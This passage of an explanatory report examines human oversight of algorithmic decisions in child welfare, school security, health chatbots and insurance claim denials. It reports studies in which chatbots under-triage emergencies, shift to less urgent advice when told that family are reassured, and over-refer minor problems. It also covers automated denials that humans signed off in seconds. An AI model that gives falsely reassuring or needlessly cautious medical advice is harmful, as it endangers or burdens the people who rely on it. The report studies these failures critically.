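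We shouldn't read the 62 as an error rate, because the test compared the tool's scores with the opinions of senior staff, and nobody checked the scores against what later happened to the children. Experienced officials can be wrong as a group, as the Mie case shows. The centres also picked the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and different decisions, so they weren't a typical month's work. But we don't need a follow-up study to know that a very low score is wrong for a child who describes near-fatal violence.

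The evaluators set three conditions for a national launch. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, no high-risk case could receive a low score, and the tool had to fit into an urgent meeting. Perhaps no tool or official could meet the second condition. The evaluators demanded this much even though an official would always make the final decision. They didn't accept this as protection, because centres all over Japan would use the tool in their own ways. Staff in the test worried that a low score would give new colleagues a false first impression. In April 2023, almost half of Japan's child welfare officers had been in the job for less than three years.

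The tool more or less met the third condition but failed the other two, and the government postponed it. Human checking worked here, in circumstances about as favourable as they could be. The reviewers knew the cases well and had time to compare each score with the file. No family was waiting, and the people who received the results could stop the whole system. A caseworker who sees one odd score during an emergency has almost none of these advantages.

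The check came late, after the developers had nearly finished the prototype. Trying the questions on a few dozen old files in 2021 might have exposed the same weakness very cheaply. Kishimoto and Kudo think Japanese public bodies find it especially hard to abandon a project once it has begun, and they want agencies to write down the stopping conditions before a project starts.

### More alarms than anyone can check

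The national tool's main fault was scoring children in danger too low. Tools that give too many high scores cause a different problem for the people who check those scores.

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports, and 20 of the children are in serious danger. A tool flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. It misses four children in danger and raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real.

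This tool is still useful. If the agency has enough staff to investigate 40 families thoroughly and picks them at random from the 114 it has flagged, it will reach five or six of the 20 children. If it picked 40 at random from all 1,000 reports, it would probably reach one at most. Workers don't choose at random, so the gain over their own judgment would be smaller. But about ten endangered children would be among the 74 flagged families that get no thorough investigation, and the agency would have a record of the warning about each of them.

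Frequent false alarms also wear down the reviewer. Someone who dismisses every alarm without reading it will be right six times out of seven, and will seldom hear about the mistakes. To do better, the reviewer needs facts the tool doesn't have and enough time to find them.

Los Angeles County had a much worse ratio. Its pilot, Project AURA, identified 171 of the highest-risk cases but raised 3,829 false alarms, about 22 for each true one, according to 17sog (2026), the newsletter that carries Project Milk Carton's investigation. The county reported that it couldn't respond effectively to so many alerts, and dropped the tool. It later tested a separate model in three offices, said in late 2024 that child safety had improved there, and decided to expand it. AURA's failure is therefore evidence about one tool's threshold and design, and doesn't prove that Los Angeles could never use a score.

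In Illinois, the alarms were extreme as well as numerous. The state's child-protection department bought Rapid Safety Feedback in 2016 for $366,000, without competitive bids. The tool scored each child's probability of death or serious injury from 1 to 100. More than 4,100 children scored 90 or above, and 369 children under nine scored 100. If the scores were accurate, about 3,700 of the children scoring 90 or above would have died or been seriously injured. A caseworker responsible for several of these children could see that harm was far less common than the scores predicted, but had no way to tell which high scores to believe.

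Meanwhile, children whose deaths made the news had not received high scores. The department's director, B.J. Walker, ended the programme in December 2017 because it wasn't reliably finding the cases that mattered most. 17sog doesn't report that any caseworker closed one of those cases because of a low score, so there is no basis for saying the tool caused the deaths. It failed to prevent them and took up attention that might have gone elsewhere. In both places the reviewers lacked time, and in Illinois the score also gave them too little information to set priorities.

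### When AI writes the record

After postponing its risk score, the Japanese government turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews. In the time studies that Nomura Research Institute cites, welfare officers spent between 31% and 60% of their time on inquiries and paperwork, and between 8% and 18% on interviews and home visits. If software did some of the writing, officers could see more children, which they failed to do in Mie.

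But a summary also limits what later reviewers can check. Under the Japanese plan, the system automatically deletes the sound recording after processing it, and keeps the transcript and summary for a limited period. The officer who held the interview can notice a mistake while the memory is fresh. A supervisor can compare the summary with the transcript, but can't check whether the transcript is accurate, or hear that a boy paused for a long time before saying that everything was fine. Keeping the recording longer would allow these checks but give the family less privacy.

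A child-protection case in the Australian state of Victoria shows how badly the first check can fail, even when the writer knows the facts. In 2024, the state's information commissioner reported on a worker who had used ChatGPT while preparing a report to help the Children's Court decide about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. According to information the department held, the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report described the doll as a sign of the parents' strengths, because they had given the child age-appropriate toys.

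The worker was fully in the loop, since nothing reached the court until the worker submitted it. The worker also had the information, authority and child protection training to remove the sentence about the toy. But reading one's own draft is a weak check, especially when the prose is fluent and a toy would be a good sign in most families. ChatGPT probably contributed a plausible general statement, and the worker failed to notice what it meant in this case. The commissioner found that the report had played down the risk to the child, although this didn't change the outcome in court.

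The worker had also entered personal information about the family into ChatGPT, which sent it to a company outside the department's control. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for its child-protection staff. The block removes this risk, but it also rules out the time savings that Japan is after. The problem went beyond one worker's carelessness. The department had not given its staff specific guidance on generative AI, and nearly 900 of its employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

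### Alarms that a person had already reviewed

In October 2025 an AI system that scans school camera footage for guns raised an alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't realise it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers arrived, pointed guns at a 16-year-old boy who had been holding an empty crisp packet, and handcuffed him.

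The reviewers in this case had enough information and time, and they reached the right answer, but they could not control what happened next because the principal had already received the alert. Their cancellation could help only if it reached her before she called the officer. The AI triggered the alert by mistaking the packet for a gun, but the police came because the principal acted on it without knowing it had been cancelled. If the system had sent her nothing until security staff confirmed a weapon, she would have had no reason to contact the officer. In a real shooting, the same rule would delay the warning by however long the confirmation took.

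By contrast, a human reviewer agreed with software that flagged a father in San Francisco, in a case Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times in 2022. The man's toddler had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where software that looks for new images of child abuse flagged one. A Google reviewer confirmed the flag, and the company closed his account and reported him.

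Google later said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. Even a careful reviewer couldn't have known from the picture alone that a nurse had asked for it. The software and the human check both failed because they assessed the photograph without the conversation that explained it. A second or third reviewer with the same picture would probably have agreed with the first.

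The police investigated the father under a warrant that covered everything in his Google account, and concluded that no crime had occurred. He appealed to Google again and included the police report. The company still refused to restore the account, which held his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years.

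## What if the only human is the patient or the parent?

The father in San Francisco showed his photographs to a doctor, who made the diagnosis. Many parents now ask a chatbot first, which leaves the parent as the only human in the loop. Trained doctors often accepted wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, and a parent is even less equipped to check it.

In June 2026, 29% of American adults told KFF (2026), a health-policy research group, that they used AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from about 17% two years earlier. Among people who had used it for health in the past year, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician, according to KFF figures cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients. If a chatbot wrongly reassures one of these people, no clinician may ever see the mistake.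 *CARE-Bench* also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about people's own symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

### What gets lost in the conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to handle medical scenarios as if they were at home. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios written by three doctors. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used one of three AI models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

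The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but much of that ability never reached the participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | Under 35% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | Under 35% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | Under 35% |

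The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of what was necessary, though seven of those participants supplied more later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which details matter.

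Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were right, little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant, when asked to explain their choices, said that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

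In one scenario, a young man has bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from bright light. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other, who hadn't said that the headache came on suddenly, to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, but a terrible headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention anyway because it can also mean meningitis. The chatbot could also have asked how the pain began.

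Naming the condition matters less than going to the right place, because a hospital can make the diagnosis. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care in at most 44% of cases, about as often as those without one. The chatbots didn't improve this decision, but they didn't make it worse than a web search would have. The models alone were right in only 56% of cases. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

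The participants were also paid £2.25 to handle imaginary illnesses. A frightened parent might write a more muddled message but also try harder and notice more.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Changing how chatbots converse may help more. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described real symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate.

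The chatbot was counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported getting from a clinician. Only 1,228 users reported one. In a sample of these cases, the chatbot also did better than doctors who read the same conversations but couldn't ask their own questions. These results suggest that a good interview can recover much of what people leave out. Google's researchers didn't test whether users understood the list or went to the right place afterwards, which is where Bean's participants had the most trouble.

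Developers often test chatbots with simulated patients because real ones are slow to recruit and a mistake could hurt them. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests on health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. The tests exposed failures when users played down their symptoms, and the developers then fixed the failures. Simulation is useful for finding faults, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulations chose the right level of care 57% of the time and poorly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

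### How well do chatbots judge urgency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They reported that in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department at once.

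That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency. It therefore seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and struggled with patients who were still coping but getting worse. It also overestimated urgency, advising a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses about problems that people could safely watch at home.

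The researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask anything. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect typical use, because it had designed the product so people could ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases through six newer general-purpose models, but not ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency cases, 17% of the answers weren't urgent enough in the original format. When the patient's message and the model's answer were both in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%.

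That rise doesn't necessarily mean the models gave worse advice. All of those prose answers recommended same-day care, and many prose answers across the study made the next step depend on something the patient had to check. A doctor grading the answer may have trouble deciding whether "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" counts as sending someone to hospital. For a parent, the usefulness of that advice depends on how well they can recognise bad breathing in a small child.

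*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) tested more recent consumer models and let them answer freely. Each model got 150 questions about the lungs and breathing, including 50 about emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough for four of those 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight and Grok 4.1 for eleven. The researchers deliberately chose many dangerous cases, so parents would see such errors far less often than these numbers suggest. But a parent whose child is having an emergency still faces a risk of that size, even if the chatbot was right about all the child's earlier, milder illnesses.

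There is less evidence about children. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, GPT-4o agreed with doctors about the urgency of 76% of children's emergency cases, while nurses agreed with them on 53% and Grok 3 on 47%. GPT-4o's result is encouraging, but a family at home first has to decide whether to go to hospital at all.

### Compared with what?

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which one in five people who used AI for health gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason. The share was larger among young people and those on low incomes. "Ask a doctor instead" is poor advice for people who can't afford one or can't get an appointment for three weeks. Their real alternatives are to search the web, ask a relative or wait and see.

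Suppose 1,000 parents consult a chatbot, and ten of their children need emergency care. If the chatbot underestimates the urgency of one emergency in ten, it will wrongly reassure one of those ten families, which is a serious harm. But if four of the ten families would have stayed at home without the chatbot, and all ten follow its advice, three more children reach hospital in time. If all ten would have gone anyway, the chatbot only does harm. Bean's results make it plausible that some parents would have stayed at home, since people underestimated urgency with or without AI, but the results also suggest that many parents wouldn't act on good advice.

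A parent may find false reassurance from a chatbot harder to doubt than a bad search result, because the chatbot answers the parent's own question fluently, while a search shows several pages that may disagree. Disclaimers that the system isn't qualified to give medical advice have also become rare, falling from 26% of AI answers to medical questions in 2022 to 1% in 2025, according to research described by EMARKETER. Bringing them back would do little to help a parent at night, who needs to know which questions the chatbot hasn't asked.

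Ramaswamy's team doesn't want people to give up these tools. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team advises them to seek care directly for worrying or worsening symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or confusion.

### A feverish baby at two in the morning

Suppose a mother types that her baby is hot and won't settle, and that his grandmother thinks he is teething. She doesn't mention that he is eight weeks old and has a temperature of 38.4°C, which are the two most important facts.

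England's national guideline treats a temperature of 38°C or more in a baby under three months as a sign of possible serious illness, even if he looks well. Roughly one in ten feverish babies of this age has a serious bacterial infection, most often in the urinary tract, and there may be few other signs at first. A two-year-old with the same temperature who is drinking and playing can usually stay at home. The mother's first message would fit either child, so any answer to it would be a guess. A safe chatbot would first ask questions like these:

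| Question | Worrying answer | What the parent should do |
|---|---|---|
| How old is he, and what is his temperature? | Under three months and 38°C or more | Have a clinician examine him urgently, even if he seems well |
| | Three to six months and 39°C or more | Phone a doctor or nurse line now |
| Does he wake and respond as usual? | Floppy, very hard to wake, or a weak or high-pitched cry | Call an ambulance |
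| How is he breathing? | Grunting, or the skin pulls in between his ribs | Call an ambulance |
| What does his skin look like? | Blue, grey or blotchy, or a rash that doesn't fade under a glass | Call an ambulance |
| Is he feeding and wetting nappies? | Refusing feeds, or far fewer wet nappies | Phone a doctor or nurse line now |

The first answer shows that this baby needs to see someone tonight. The chatbot now only has to find out whether he needs an ambulance, so it shouldn't go on to discuss possible causes. It should tell the mother that the urgency is because of his age, and that teething doesn't explain a fever like this. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that reassurance from friends or family made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its advice in borderline cases, and just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. The chatbot should also warn her not to wait to see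 whether medicine brings the fever down, because a falling temperature doesn't rule out a serious infection.

The mother still decides, but she no longer has to judge a diagnosis. She has one rule, which she can check on a health service's website or by phoning a nurse, and a short list of signs she can look for. The rule is simple enough for a company to program directly, so the advice for a young baby doesn't depend on how the model interprets her message.

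### When a teenager asks alone

The only human may be a parent asking on behalf of an eight-week-old, or a 14-year-old using her phone to ask for herself. In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands fully what it involves. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after a 1985 case in which a mother, Victoria Gillick, objected to doctors giving girls contraceptive advice without their parents' knowledge. The clinician judges competence separately for each decision, so a girl may be able to consent to a vaccination but not to a major operation.

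She doesn't need to be competent in this sense to read about contraception or acne, but her competence matters when she acts on an answer, for example by stopping her daily asthma inhaler because she feels fine. A nurse would check whether she understood that she feels fine because of the inhaler, and would probably encourage her to talk to a parent. A chatbot could ask the same questions, but it would have to judge her understanding from typed replies, perhaps without knowing her age.

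In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT had revealed four earlier suicide attempts, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. The next month, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager can now link their accounts. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and the company alerts the parent if the reviewers find signs of acute distress.

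The reviewers can stop a false alarm before it frightens a family, but they can't help a teenager whose messages the software never flags. Tests on adult cases give some reason to worry about automated detection. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote to ChatGPT Health as a man with suicidal thoughts. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 versions, but in none when they added normal blood test results to his message. The banner is separate from the parental alert, so this is only indirect evidence about how well the alerts work.

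A parent may also be the wrong person to alert. A boy may be in distress because his father hits him, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged messages may not find that out. Doctors can keep what a competent teenager tells them confidential, partly because some young people would otherwise stay away. Similarly, a teenager who fears an alert can use another chatbot or refuse to link accounts.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

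On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself, according to the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but didn't tell the police.

Families, survivors and the province have since sued. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled the team. The complaints filed in September blame staff responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. In a statement quoted in WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane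 had any part in the decision and denied that public relations had influenced it. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

If the allegation is true, the reviewers read the conversations and reached a sound conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police, and that the company has promised to notify the authorities of credible threats.

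A lower threshold for calling the police would also do harm. Novelists and angry teenagers write about shootings too, and a false alarm can bring armed officers, as it did for the boy in Baltimore. A reviewer who sees only the chat can't tell whether there are guns in the house, just as Google's reviewer couldn't tell that a nurse had asked for the father's photographs. But the police can find out, which is a reason to refer a case while the reviewer is still unsure, provided that officers treat the referral as a request to check and not as proof of a plan.

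Closing the account supplied none of those missing facts, and it ended the only conversations the reviewers knew to read. The 18-year-old opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't find out until after the shooting.

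## Who is responsible when the reviewer only signs?

According to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI's reviewers reached the right conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it. Patients accuse American health insurers of employing doctors who had the authority to stop a denial but signed it without examining the case. Lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, could settle whether such a signature counts as a review, and who pays if it doesn't.

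### Three hundred thousand denials

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It lists the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim isn't listed for the test or treatment billed, the software marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs off. PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, but it raises the same question about the reviewer. Internal records showed that the medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

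One director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. If she worked 40 eight-hour days, she had at most 9.5 seconds for each claim.

| Time per claim | Time needed for 121,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 40 hours, or one hour per working day |
| 9.5 seconds | Every working hour in the two months |
| 1 minute | About one working year |
| 4 minutes | About four working years |

In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made before the patient gets the treatment. Some directors complained that even this was too short to do a good job, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. At that speed, Cigna would have needed about 25 doctors to review this one director's claims. She could have taken more care with a few of them but could not have reviewed them all. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards,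 so it knew how fast they were working.

Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), calling the 1.2 seconds inaccurate and saying that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals. Directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. This defence has some merit, since a doctor can quickly see the mismatch when a plan covers a test only for certain conditions and the bill lists none of them.

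But a reviewer who only takes a quick look won't notice that the list is wrong for a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his bones hurt, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

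The system also removed a financial deterrent to denying small claims, a protection separate from error-checking. A conventional denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. Once doctors could deny these claims in bulk, doing so became worthwhile. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

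In March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits but let some of them sue for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests. Cigna's plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News quotes Drozd's view that treating a push of a button as enough "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". At this stage judges assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the directors did.

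On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million Cigna members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery

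The UnitedHealth case is about nH Predict, a tool built by the company's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of further care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

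According to the newsletter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, a reviewer couldn't add a single day without missing it. If the target was an average, reviewers would have to balance longer stays with shorter ones. Either way, employees with the formal power to depart from the forecast would have had a strong reason to follow it.

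The original complaint also alleges that the company dismissed employees who didn't follow the tool, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealth denies nearly all the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

The often-repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict covers only denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since a frail 91-year-old may not appeal however strong the case is.

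In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed two based on the insurance contract. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised a review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, including any on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. As of early September 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named patients.

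Both lawsuits depend heavily on what the insurers promised. If an insurer's documents had said that software would decide, its members would have a much weaker claim that it broke a promise. Patients with such a plan would need a law that requires a real review whatever the contract says.

### Do the new state laws ask for more than a signature?

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a rule the Cigna plaintiffs rely on. Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies the same principle to AI. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The tool also may not base its output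 solely on data about a group, and a forecast based only on data from six million other people fits that description.

Since mid-2026, Arizona's House Bill 2175 has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws therefore require more than a signature, and more than California's AB 1979, which protects only a clinician's ability to judge. A director who approves 50 denials in ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor described, isn't reviewing them individually, and one who never opens the file can't have considered the patient's history. But neither law sets a minimum review time. An insurer could give its doctors 30 seconds per case, enough to open and glance at each file, and a regulator would have to prove that this wasn't a review.

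The two laws regulate denials but let insurers use software alone to approve claims. That makes sense, because an insurer gains money from a wrongful denial and loses it from a wrongful approval. However, state insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers who fund their own health plans, and federal law largely displaces it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people that covered Lokken. Separate federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review Medicare Advantage denials.

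### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the person nearest the failure protects the reputations of the technology and the people who chose it.

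*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with a suspect. The three companies that supplied the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the software. The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had adopted it over local opposition.

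The detective could have discovered through ordinary police work that the match was wrong. Green accepts that operators shouldn't be immune from blame, but he thinks their share should depend on whether the agency should have been using the tool at all and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to oversee it. By that test, a Cigna director who signed 121,000 claims deserves some blame, but much less than the executives who designed the process and tracked its speed.

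ProPublica printed the names of three directors next to their totals, but the patients sued the company. Plan members have a contract with an insurer, or a claim against whoever runs their plan, so blame tends to fall on the organization rather than the reviewer. Misdiagnosed patients, by contrast, usually blame their doctor first.

### The doctor's double bind

*Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 article in The BMJ by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's output but the lump is harmless, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delayed cancer treatment if the AI is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue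 that regulators have in effect made clinicians, who are already working at the limits of their time and attention, the final guarantors of software they can't inspect.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist runs a greater legal risk by overruling an AI that is right than by agreeing with one that is wrong. In 2025 a team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the radiologist had no AI, about 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% sided with the patient. That share fell to about half when jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms, although this information made much less difference in a parallel case about lung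 cancer.

In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked mock jurors to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, jurors judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, jurors were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

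The participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Still, both results suggest that agreeing with the AI is legally safer for a doctor. If doctors believe this, they have a selfish reason to accept its errors, in addition to the automation bias found in the experiments on missed errors. The thyroid specialist would then order the biopsy. Making her personally responsible for independent judgment could therefore make her less likely to exercise it.

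In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues raise a broader objection. They argue that clinicians don't work in conditions that let them question an AI's output, and that AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no single reviewer can counter. They add that a lone reviewer, whom oversight rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, a skin cancer tool might work well for women on average and for dark-skinned patients on average but badly for dark-skinned women, and one doctor may see too few of them to notice. In poorer countries, where a clinician may have an enormous number of patients, they think relying on someone always being available to check could add to the danger.

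They propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI as one input to a discussion about the patient, communities would govern these systems and could suspend harmful ones, and liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The first remedy would do little for a doctor with three seconds per patient, which is too little time for a discussion. Moving liability would give the people who set that doctor's schedule a reason to change it.

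### Green's case against oversight policies

Green makes the most sustained argument that governments should stop relying on a human check. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official papers on government algorithms and sorted them by what they ask of the human:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. They include documents in which Allegheny County defends its risk tool by pointing to its workers' freedom to disagree.
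- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, usually meaning that the person can override the system, understands it and weighs other information as well.

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. Police officers in London judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk tools to detain people recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" human input helps little more, because explanations can increase trust in wrong answers and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

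The second objection follows from the first, because promising a check that doesn't work makes a bad tool look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score does change some sentences, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do so.

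The promise of a human check also lets officials promote a tool while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by describing it as only a second opinion. Green adds that even perfect reviewers wouldn't solve this problem. They would correct a tool's mistakes but also make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't have the tool at all.

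He doesn't want to remove the human and let the software decide. He wants agencies to prove their case before they use a tool, in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report that answers these questions:

1. **Is this a use that should be banned outright?** Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
2. **How much individual discretion does the decision need, and how trustworthy is the algorithm?** If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, software can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
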